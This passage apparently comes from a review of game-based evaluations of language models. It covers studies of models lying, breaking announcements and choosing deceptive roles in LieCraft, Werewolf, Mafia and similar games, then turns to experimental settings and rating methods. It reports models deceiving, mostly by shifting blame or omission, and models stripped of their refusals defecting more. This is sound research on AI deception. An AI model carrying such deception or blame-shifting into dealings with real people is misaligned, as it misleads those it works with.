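In the mixed groups, one or two of the five players used a different model from the rest. A single Llama announcing first among four GPTs earned 0.82 a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the GPTs earned 2.37. Among four Claudes, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claudes 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted throughout. When Claude and GPT played together, each earned 2.00. Both started by falsely announcing the cheap meal, and by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing the expensive one.

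Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Their figures give only weak support for this. In the group with four Claudes, Llama's order matched a Claude's announcement 55% of the time, but a Claude's order matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. If Llama relied more on announcements, its rate should be the higher of the two. Llama may favour the cheap meal whatever the others announce, as it did when playing with copies of itself. And when two Llamas joined three GPTs, the Llamas came out well ahead, with 4.38 against 1.53, which the paper's explanation doesn't predict.

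Running the same groups without announcements would show whether Llama loses because of how it reads the announcements. If it still lost by the same amount, that couldn't be the cause. Either way, results from uniform groups are a poor guide to mixed ones. Five Llamas together earned higher payoffs than five GPTs or five Claudes, but a lone Llama earned less than the other players in its group.

### LieCraft and the choice to deceive

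When a prompt assigns a model to the evil team, its lies show how well it deceives. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets each model choose between an honest side and a deceptive one, so the choice is evidence about the model's disposition.

Five players go on three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn everyone's role. In each of up to five events, every player adds a card that helps or harms the mission. The cards are then shuffled and revealed, so nobody can be sure who played which. The players discuss what happened, vote on whether to go on, and finally try to identify a defector. Only the cooperators' accusations count. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission without being caught.

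A cooperator sometimes has to play a harmful card because of a bad draw. Even five cooperators playing perfectly have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards in a mission, so a defector can plausibly blame a harmful card on the draw.

The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. The rules stayed the same, but the story varied across ten themes, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. The table shows how often some of the models chose to cooperate.

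| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | Average of ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

These models are old, but they differed in how much the theme affected them. Gemma cooperated every time as an insurer and 12% of the time as a police officer, although the underlying game was identical. Gemini's rate was low under all ten themes. For a model like Gemma, a rate measured under one theme is a poor guide to its rate under the others.

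The average cooperation rate is flawed because one theme reverses what cooperation means. Its players are criminals, and a defector works with undercover police. Claude's cooperation rate was lowest in that theme, at 74%, which hardly counts against its honesty.

Players are also under pressure to defect, because the player with the most points wins and the researchers set the rewards to make defecting worth the risk. Gemini may have been following the scoring more closely than Claude. To see how far incentives explain the choice, the researchers multiplied rewards by ten for the open models. Scaling all the rewards had little effect on most of them, but scaling only the reward for catching a defector could change their choices noticeably.

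*LieCraft* also measures skill at defecting and at identifying defectors. The first is measured by how often a defector sabotages the mission and outscores the cooperators. The second is measured by scoring accusations. When one of four other players is a defector, a correct accusation earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1.25, so a random accusation averages about 0.06 points. Claude was the best defector and Gemini the best at identifying defectors. Across the 12 models, those better at one skill tended to be better at the other.

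But letting models choose their roles makes these skill scores harder to compare. Each model played at least 300 games, or 900 missions, and Claude defected in about 5% of its missions. Its score as a defector may therefore rest on only about 50 missions, and Claude may have picked ones that suited it. Letting the models choose in some games and assigning their roles in others would provide both measurements.

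### Evidence for the labels

A program can reliably label an act as deceptive or honest when it has something definite to check, such as whether the number a player announced matches the number it played. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) goes further by scripting the whole situation. The model joins a hidden-role game in the sixth round as the secret leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It can tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. Every model faces the same situation, and its answer is easy to classify.

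Checks that look only for false statements miss most deception in free conversation. In *LieCraft*, Olson and colleagues sorted defectors' successful deceptive speech into false statements, omissions, attempts to influence others, and shifting blame. False statements made up no more than 9% of this speech for any model. None of Claude's deceptive speech fell into that category, and half of it was shifting blame.

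Human readers can recognise a misleading hint, but they are slow and often disagree. They should see what the player knew when it spoke, and at least two should label the same sample. Agreement should be measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers agree on 90 of 100 statements, and each labels 20 as deceptive. They would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the statements by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

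Readers also apply what they expect of human liars to language models. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), on Werewolf in Chinese, takes its candidate cues from research on human deception but warns that this research doesn't validate them for language models. The analysis also adjusts for the model and text length. Otherwise, a supposed sign of lying might just be one model's style.

Another language model can label far more text than people can. GPT-4o did this in *LieCraft*, and a blind human check of 100 cases showed strong agreement, with a kappa above 0.8. But GPT-4o was also one of the players, so a judge from another model family would have been safer. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026), GPT-4-Turbo instead read transcripts of Mafia games without being told the roles and tried to name the mafia. It did worse on 35 games between copies of GPT-4o than on 28 games between people. Kao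 takes this as a sign that the models deceived better than people did. But the judge might also have had trouble because the innocent models sounded as evasive as the mafia, so the result is weak evidence about the lies themselves.

A deception's effect on listeners is a more direct measure of whether it worked. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the hidden-role game Among Us, treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. Researchers can measure these shifts by privately asking each listener, before and after a statement, whom it suspects.

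A model's private reasoning can contain information that its public talk doesn't, such as an intention to lie. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) secretly changed one Werewolf player's goal, either to staying alive or to making its own team lose. When the player's reasoning texts were grouped automatically, the groups mostly matched its goal, while its public talk revealed much less. However, the goal was in the player's prompt, so the texts may have differed partly because the model repeated it. The player's moves provided independent evidence. As the Doctor, Qwen 3.5 27B used its protection on itself 38% of the time when told to care only about survival, up from 6%.

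What a model writes about its decision also depends on what it is told to write. In *When Agents Lie*, which used repeated games and required players to write a plan, most broken announcements were premeditated. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, which used single rounds, players had to give only an action and brief reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Because the instructions differed, these results don't show that models plan their lies in repeated games and lie without noticing in single rounds. The written plans and reasoning also may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. A written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception if the model then acts on it, but the absence of such a plan is poor evidence of honesty.

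### Whether lying in a game predicts dishonesty elsewhere

An obvious objection is that lying in a game is legitimate play. Philosophers have made similar points about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hugo Grotius's view that nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to be told untruths, and Thomas Carson's case of two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same in return. Carson argues that the negotiators aren't lying, because neither vouches for the truth of what they say. Game designers call the space in which ordinary social rules are suspended the "magic circle", and Olson and colleagues accept that it undermines many game-based tests.

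The objection is convincing for Avalon, where every player has agreed to be deceived. It is weaker for announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, since the rules neither require nor invite false ones. It also assumes that a model can tell a game from a real interaction. An agent haggling with a supplier may treat the conversation as a game in which deception is allowed, although the supplier never agreed to be deceived.

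*LieCraft* gives some evidence of a magic circle, in which models treat deception as more acceptable because the setting is playful. Nine of the 12 models cooperated less in the fantasy quest than they did on average. But Gemma 3 27B cooperated far more in the fantasy quest than as a police officer.

*Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game that never instructs the models to deceive, yet all of them did, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. The researchers expect these rates to matter in real use because the game, like many real deployments, gives each agent a goal, gives some agents information that others lack, and lets them decide how to act. This similarity is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't guarantee that models will behave similarly in deployment.

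Their other result is better evidence. Two methods for making models more honest, developed in settings where models report on themselves, also reduced deception in the game. In *LieCraft*, researchers altered open models so that they no longer refused harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, though Qwen and Llama changed less. In both cases, a change aimed at behaviour outside the game also affected behaviour inside it, so the two kinds of behaviour seem to share some cause.

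A model's deception rate in a game still may not predict its rate at work. The rates in *When Agents Lie* don't even carry over well from one game to another, since Llama broke 98% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons. The models' ranking was more consistent, with Llama breaking the most announcements in five of the six games and Claude the fewest in four. But there were only three models, and many of Llama's broken announcements did no harm, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would be more honest with a customer.

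Researchers could test for dishonesty more directly by adding a rule to one version of the prompt that announcements must be true, with no penalty for breaking it. If a model then stops lying, it was probably treating its earlier lies as part of the game. If it keeps lying, it is breaking a rule for its own benefit, which is much closer to dishonesty at work.

After the last round, the researcher can also show the model the full record of its moves and ask it to tell the organiser how many of its announcements it kept. The researcher can check the answer against the record, and the organiser never agreed to be deceived. If a model bluffed throughout the match and then reports accurately, it can evidently tell an opponent from the person it works for. If its report is false, the researcher should give it a simple counting task of the same length to rule out a miscount.

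## Setting the conditions of a match and checking for faults

The rules of a game leave many settings open, such as how the prompt describes the players and what the harness does with a reply it can't parse. These settings can change a result as much as switching models, so each one needs checking.

| Setting | Why it can change the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and stated goal | Models react to phrasing, and scoring points calls for different play from beating the others | Write the prompt in several equivalent ways |
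| Names of the game and its moves | The model may repeat play it has read about | Change the game's name and the names of the moves separately |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning can improve play or reverse a choice | Run a low and a high setting |
| Memory | A model can respond only to what its prompt still contains | Vary how many past rounds it sees, and in what format |
| Tools | Code or a solver adds skill of its own | Run the match with and without them |
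| Message limits | A short limit can cut off a promise or a defence | Count the messages that reach the limit, and double it in a sample |
| Seating order | Speaking last, or having one's favourite option listed first, can help | Give every model every seat equally often |
| Other players | Their defections and mistakes change the match | Give every model the same opponents, then try mixed groups |

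### Wording, goals and payoffs

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prompt included a persona, a description of the character the model should play, written in plain, descriptive or tabular form. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% with the descriptive one. For each part of the prompt, the table shows the largest gap in cooperation between versions, in percentage points.

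| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the match history | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Each version had 30 runs. Taking the largest of several gaps exaggerates small effects, and Gemini's 14-point gap could be due to chance. The three large persona gaps are too big to be chance, although the descriptive version may have added some emphasis that the plain one lacked.

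The same change of persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, less than against a copy of itself. When one copy defects, the other has a reason to defect too, so a small difference can grow during a match. The effect on DeepSeek, however, was slightly smaller against its copy. Researchers should therefore test their wording with the kind of opponent they will use in the main experiment.

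The scale of the payoffs can matter just as much. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. Each prompt also described the player as cooperative or selfish, and Grok and Qwen3 cooperated more at every scale when described as selfish. The story in the prompt may explain this, because the players were suspects under interrogation, and a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police.

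In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made GPT-5 models and several others choose the best outcome for the group 15 to 30 points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. *SODE* kept the payoffs the same and added a reminder about the long term, which changed how a reasoning model played but had little effect on a model without reasoning training.

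Some of these changes ought to affect behaviour. Increasing the temptation to defect changes the situation, so a model that responds to it may be behaving sensibly. Presenting the same game in a table instead of a paragraph shouldn't affect behaviour, because the situation is unchanged. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the experiment which changes are relevant to the claim being tested. If an irrelevant change moves cooperation by 20 points, a 10-point gap between two models is poor evidence that one is more cooperative.

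### Recognition of well-known games

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) altered the Prisoner's Dilemma one step at a time. Each of four open models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, answering without written reasoning. The table shows how often the player in the first seat cooperated.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
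|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, with a hint that mutual defection is the equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name also removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Cooperate" and "Defect" also replaced by "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating until the names of the moves changed, so their cooperation depended heavily on the original names. The smallest model defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time after the game's name was removed. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models never cooperated more than 39% of the time.

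Reasoning affected play as much as the labels did. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before each move in the named game, it went from always cooperating to almost always defecting.

These models are old, and newer ones may react differently, but the procedure is easy to repeat. The neutral version isn't necessarily a better measure of a model's disposition, because a label like "Circle" hides what a move does to the other player, which a person giving an agent a real task would usually make clear. A third version with ordinary words, such as "share" and "keep", would help show whether the model responds to the meaning of the moves or to one famous pair of labels.

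Changing the names in a game may not stop a model from recognising it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15, so this is the same game. Six models still named tic-tac-toe in 59% to nearly 100% of their reasoning summaries. Adding 5 to every number, which made the winning total 30, lowered the range to 26–63%. The true recognition rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it.

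Four of the six models played at least as well in that last version as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The other two got worse, and one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, went from 90% optimal moves to 78%. Memorised positions therefore don't explain most of the skill these models showed. The result is less reassuring for tests of disposition, because a model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may also know which answer people consider admirable, while the best move in tic-tac-toe is the same whatever the game is called.

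Researchers can avoid testing models on familiar games by inventing new ones. *GENSTRAT* (2026) generates betting games that no model has seen. It used results from 50 of them to predict how strong each model would be at ten more, and the predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that unfamiliar games can rank models' skill consistently, but it doesn't show the same for cooperation.

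### Seats and partners

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go out together but one prefers the opera and the other football. In 11 of 12 pairings of different models, the pair settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which the player in seat A preferred, whichever model sat there. Opera was also listed first, so the cause could be the seat or the order of the options. Swapping the seats and reversing the list in separate matches would distinguish between the two.

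The results also depended on which models were paired. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated with one another in every round, but every match that included Llama-3-8B turned into almost constant defection.

### Varying a game automatically

Testing all these settings by hand takes a lot of work. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) automates part of it. A user describes a behaviour, such as betrayal, and a language model picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones. It then designs changes to the rules, the other players, or the tested model's instructions, and a coding agent builds the new versions. Programs and a language-model judge then label whether the tested model attempted the behaviour.

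Gu and colleagues ran five models through 204 scenarios, three times each, with an instruction to play to win. On average, the models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of runs, ranging from 13% for covert coordination to 80% for cooperation. Fig designs each scenario to make the behaviour attractive, so these are not everyday rates. Comparing scenarios with matched versions of the original games, which were available for 57 scenarios, is a fairer test of the method. In that comparison, Fig's changes raised the rate of attempts by 10.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

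In a five-round public goods game, for example, Fig had the other players contribute more after the tested model made two large contributions. This gave the model a reason to fake generosity early on, and attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 of 12 runs to 8 of 12.

Fig varies incentives systematically but usually changes several things at once. Of 177 scenarios adapted from existing games, 168 combined at least two kinds of change, so researchers can't tell from those results which change mattered. Each change has its own switch in the software, so a researcher could run the same game with one change at a time. Checking whether a result survives harmless rewording needs a separate set of prompts, because Fig isn't designed for that. Designing and building the scenarios costs about $210 per behaviour, excluding the evaluation matches.

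Automated opponents need checking as well. Human reviewers judged 13 of 30 matches realistic when the opponents followed a fixed script, and 29 of 30 when a language model handled everything except the key moves.

### The MINDGAMES competition

Faults in play can distort a ranking even when the researcher has chosen every setting well. The best evidence comes from *MINDGAMES*, the competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Its 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds:

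- **Colonel Blotto:** two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round.
- **Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma:** players chat before each of five rounds of choices.
- **Codenames:** in each team of two, one player gives one-word clues and the other guesses which words on the board they refer to.
- **Secret Mafia:** two of six players secretly belong to the Mafia.

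Teams could revise their agents during an open stage from July to October. The final stage, in October and November, started with fresh ratings and covered 4,264 games. One division admitted only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

The competition ranked agents, each consisting of a model and its prompts, training and tools. The team In2AI came first in both divisions across the first three games with the same 8-billion-parameter model, which it had trained on game play. In the unlimited division, the team beat agents built on the far larger GPT-5. In another team's own tests of Secret Mafia, GPT-5-mini won 15% of its games with a minimal prompt and 70% when one call to the model assessed the situation and another chose the move.

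Extra memory did not always help. The RLGaming team's small Mafia agent won 25% of its test games, but 16.7% after the team added notes on earlier turns. It reached 45% only after training on games played by a stronger model. The STARS team's agent did 22% better at Colonel Blotto when it wrote code to work out its moves.

### How invalid moves distort a ranking

The four games treated invalid moves very differently, as the final-stage results show.

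| Game | What follows an invalid move | Games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then loss of the game | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The harness plays "cooperate" | 0% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then elimination; the harness corrects other night actions | 50.3% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, automatically recording "cooperate" for an invalid reply makes the error look like a choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* instead records defection after three unreadable replies. If 10% of a model's replies were unreadable and it cooperated in half of the rest, its cooperation rate would be 55% under the first rule and 45% under the second. The payoff study limits this distortion by requiring that no more than 2% of decisions in a run use the default.

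Errors occurred in 444 of Secret Mafia's 882 final-stage games, and the error rate was much higher in the small-model division. That division's five top-ranked agents each played between 106 and 132 games, and each had only one game without errors. The winner, from RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and an opponent forfeited in 61 of those 129.

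RLGaming's agent won about 95 of its 130 games (73%). If it won all 61 games in which an opponent forfeited, it won only 34 of the other 69, or 49%. Its true record in those 69 games could be better, but the 73% win rate doesn't rule out an ordinary player that made few mistakes. *MINDGAMES* also describes forfeits inconsistently. Under its rules, the game continues without the eliminated player, but its error counts treat the game as terminated.

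In an invented example, two equally skilled models, P and Q, never make an invalid move, and each wins half of the games that nobody forfeits. P happens to meet more error-prone opponents.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 100 | 100 |
| Won because the opponent forfeited | 40 | 10 |
| Won in the remaining games | 30 of 60 | 45 of 90 |
| Overall win rate | 70% | 55% |
| Win rate without forfeits | 50% | 50% |

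If a player's opponents forfeit a share *f* of games and the player wins a share *w* of the rest, its overall win rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*w*. P's 15-point lead comes entirely from its opponents forfeiting more often.

### Separating errors from skill

The simplest remedy is to report error rates beside the scores. *MINDGAMES* recommends separately counting games in which the model made an error, games in which another player did, and forfeits by each side. It also suggests that if more than about 30% of games contain an error, and games that end early typically last less than half their normal length, the ranking mostly reflects who survived other players' failures. The threshold comes from only four games, so it is a rule of thumb.

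Researchers should also report results with and without the faulty games. Leaving them out would hide a weakness, because an agent that forfeits a fifth of its games would be unreliable in practical use too. Excluding them can also change the mix of opponents and positions in the results. In Rada and Lisý's tic-tac-toe matches, GPT-OSS 120B failed to give a legal move in 8 of 100 games against a perfect opponent but in 23 of 100 against a weaker one, possibly because the weaker player led it into unfamiliar positions.

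Giving every model the same reliable opponents removes much of the problem. The competition's organisers released a frozen set of reference opponents, called MG-Ref, with three agents for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia. They chose highly ranked small-model agents that made relatively few errors. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule that rotates seats and opponents, and only its own rating changes. The fixed schedule prevents agents from raising their ratings by repeatedly beating weak opponents that are always available, as some did in the competition's open stage.

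MG-Ref works better for some games than for others. The Codenames agents gave illegal clues in 6%, 9% and 25% of their final-stage games. If all three played together, roughly a third of games would end with an illegal clue, which is above the organisers' warning level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the three reference agents had won only 18% and 2% of their games, so beating them is weak evidence of skill. The margins of error on the win rates are also wide, from 10 points in Secret Mafia to 18 in Colonel Blotto. Because the reference agents all use small models from 2025 or earlier, they may be too weak to separate today's best models.

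### What a report must state

Another group can repeat a test only if the report gives:

- the exact version of every model, the dates of the matches, the reasoning effort and the other model settings
- the full text of every prompt, including personas, hints and the stated goal
- the payoffs, the number of rounds or the rule for ending a match, and how the final score is calculated
- the names used for the game and its moves, and the results under every other wording tried
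- what each player could see and use on each turn, including past rounds, notes, messages, tools and length limits
- who played whom, in which seats, and with which random seeds
- what the harness did with unreadable and illegal replies, and how often it did so for each model
- the number of matches in each condition, with results and margins of error both with and without faulty games
- where to find the code and the complete logs, including the replies that the harness rejected

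## Ranking models within one game

After counting the faulty games separately, a researcher still has to turn the wins and losses into a ranking. If every model has played every other equally often, the average win rate is enough. This is rarely true of public leaderboards, because models join at different times and play different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its games against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones. Ratings correct for opponent strength by giving each model a number, chosen so that the difference between two models' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other.

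### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, its predicted chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 were 430 points apart in Patel's Clocktower games, which gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92%.

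After each game, the system adds *K* × (result − prediction) to a player's rating. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

The final ratings depend on the order of the games, since recent results count for more. That makes sense for people, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does neither, so it is better to fit all the games at once, using the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each player a strength *s* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). If *s* is 10^(rating/400), this is the same formula as Elo's. The software starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

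*s*ᵢ = (games won by *i*) / (sum over opponents *j* of games between *i* and *j*, divided by *s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

until every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 games, B beats C in 80 of 100, and A never meets C. A's odds against B are 1.5 and B's odds against C are 4. The rating model multiplies these to get odds of 6 for A against C, or an 86% chance of winning. Ratings are useful because they can predict unplayed matches, but the predictions are only right if a single number can describe each player's skill in the game.

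Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Clocktower Radio sets the average rating at 1,500, while *Game Arena*, the technical report on Kaggle's arena, sets the weakest model's chess rating at 0. Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating of 1,325 means that it should beat DeepSeek V3.2, the model at 0, in 99.95% of games, not that it plays like a person rated 1,325. Each pair played 40 games, which is too few to check that prediction.

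### TrueSkill

Elo and Bradley–Terry need games between two sides. Microsoft developed TrueSkill for matching players on Xbox Live, and a *rating report* on the Halite programming competition explains that it handles any number of teams, with any number of players on each. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player, a mean *μ* for the estimated skill and a standard deviation *σ* for the uncertainty about it. In a two-player game, the chance that player 1 wins is

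Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/√(2*β*² + *σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *β* is how much a player's performance varies from game to game. With the usual *β* of about 4.2, a 5-point lead in *μ* means an 80% chance of winning if both players' *σ* is 1, but only 71% if both are 5. Many leaderboards rank players by *μ* − 3*σ*, so that a newcomer can't take first place after a few lucky games.

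In a game with several players, TrueSkill treats the finishing order as a series of results in which the winner beat the runner-up, the runner-up beat the third-place player, and so on. For teams, it adds up the members' skills. After a game, it raises the winners' mean skill estimates and lowers the losers', with the largest changes for players whose skill is most uncertain.

This way of sharing credit is crude. If a well-tested model and a newcomer lose a game of Werewolf together, the newcomer's rating drops more, even if the well-tested model gave them both away. Shuffling the teams over many games corrects most of these errors, but if two models always play on the same team, more games can't show which is better.

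### What a single rating hides

Three models can form a cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points each time.

Cycles occur between real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one from the game of Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of their games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

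Many apparent cycles are noise. If three equally good models play short matches with no ties, two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so a cycle will turn up by luck a quarter of the time. In *Game Arena*'s Werewolf data, random samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, while the full set of 31,472 games contained none.

A ranking can also depend on which models entered. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats a weak model C 90% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time.

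| Opponents in the field | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of C | (60 + 90)/2 = 75% | (40 + 99)/2 = 69.5% |
| Three copies of C | (60 + 3 × 90)/4 = 82.5% | (40 + 3 × 99)/4 = 84.25% |

A has the highest average win rate when the field includes one C, and B has the highest when it includes three, although A and B play the same way in both cases. Bradley–Terry ratings don't help, because they rank models in the same order as average win rate when every pair plays equally often. The results don't fit on a single scale, even though they contain no cycle. Based on A's record against B and B's record against C, A should beat C 99.3% of the time, but it wins 90%.

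*Game Arena*'s poker results show how much a weak entrant can affect a ranking. Each of ten models played 20,000 hands against each of the others. Grok 4 came third, winning 27.1 bb/100, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its best result was against the weakest player, GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100 overall. Each of the other models played a ninth of its hands against GPT-5 mini, which added an average of 10.5 bb/100 to their scores. Without GPT-5 mini in the field, a different model might well have come third.

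In a team game, a single rating also combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception. On Clocktower Radio's leaderboard from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 7 points apart, at 1691 and 1684, but Gemini had won 81% of its games as good and 45% as evil, while DeepSeek had won 67% and 63%. This difference would matter to someone choosing a model to catch liars, though some of it could be luck because the models had played so few games.

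### Tables, roles and reference opponents

The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of pairings, with the number of games in each cell. A reader can then see a cycle or recalculate the averages without the weak entrants. Ten models make only 45 pairings, so there is little reason to leave the table out.

Rating models separately by role avoids merging deception with detection, but each rating is then based on fewer games. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models played Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair. Each model therefore played 60 matches, or about 30 on each side if it switched sides evenly.

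When different models share a team, each model's role rating still partly reflects its teammates' skill. *Game Arena* addresses this with a substitution index, which estimates how much a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in the same role. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team in every role, while GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates. The printed formula gives a positive index when the original player was better, but the accompanying text reverses the sign, so it is worth checking before reusing the index.

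When models play against fixed reference opponents, their scores depend less on which other models enter. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) had language models write programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. The scale runs from 0 for a weak demonstration program to 100 for the best program written by people, and a model's score is its expected win rate against a fixed roster of such programs. MG-Ref, the set of reference agents from the *MINDGAMES* competition, works similarly.

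But the ranking can depend on which reference opponents are used. If the only reference opponent were C from the example above, B would score 99% and A 90%, even though A usually beats B. A good set therefore needs opponents of varying strength and style, including some strong ones.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a ranking that wouldn't change when someone entered extra copies of a model. Their method, Nash averaging, works as follows.

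1. Convert each win rate *p* in the table into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, and 90% becomes 2.20.
2. Treat the table as a new game. Two imaginary players each pick a model, or choose at random from a mixture of models, and each player's payoff is the log-odds of its own pick beating the other's.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a mixture that no other pick beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its choices most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) includes a proof that there is exactly one.
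4. Score each model by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the example with the weak model C, A beats every other model, so both imaginary players always pick A. The scores are 0 for A, −0.41 for B and −2.20 for C. Copies of C get no weight in the mixture, so A stays first however many there are.

In the 70% cycle, the mixture is a third of each model, and all three score 0. If C enters twice, the two copies share C's third and the scores don't change. A plain average would put A last, at 43%, and B first, at 57%, because B beats both copies of C. The three-way tie is a reasonable result for the cycle, but it doesn't show which model beats which, so Nash averaging can't replace the table.

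A serious weakness of the method, which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge, is that a very small change in the data can cause a large change in the equilibrium. If C beats A only 51% of the time, all three models in the cycle still tie at 0. If that rate falls to 49%, neither model beats A more than half the time, so A takes all the weight, and B drops from joint first to last because it wins only 30% of its games against A. Even after 400 games between A and C, chance could easily move their win rate by two points.

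Nash averaging also doesn't let the user choose the opponents. It gives almost no weight to weak opponents, which suits a championship, but a company whose model will mostly negotiate with mediocre counterparts may care more about how the model performs against them.

Later methods extend the idea beyond two players. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third imaginary player, who picks the test and earns more when it separates the models chosen by the other two. A model's rating is what one of those two players would gain, or more often lose, by switching to that model at the equilibrium.

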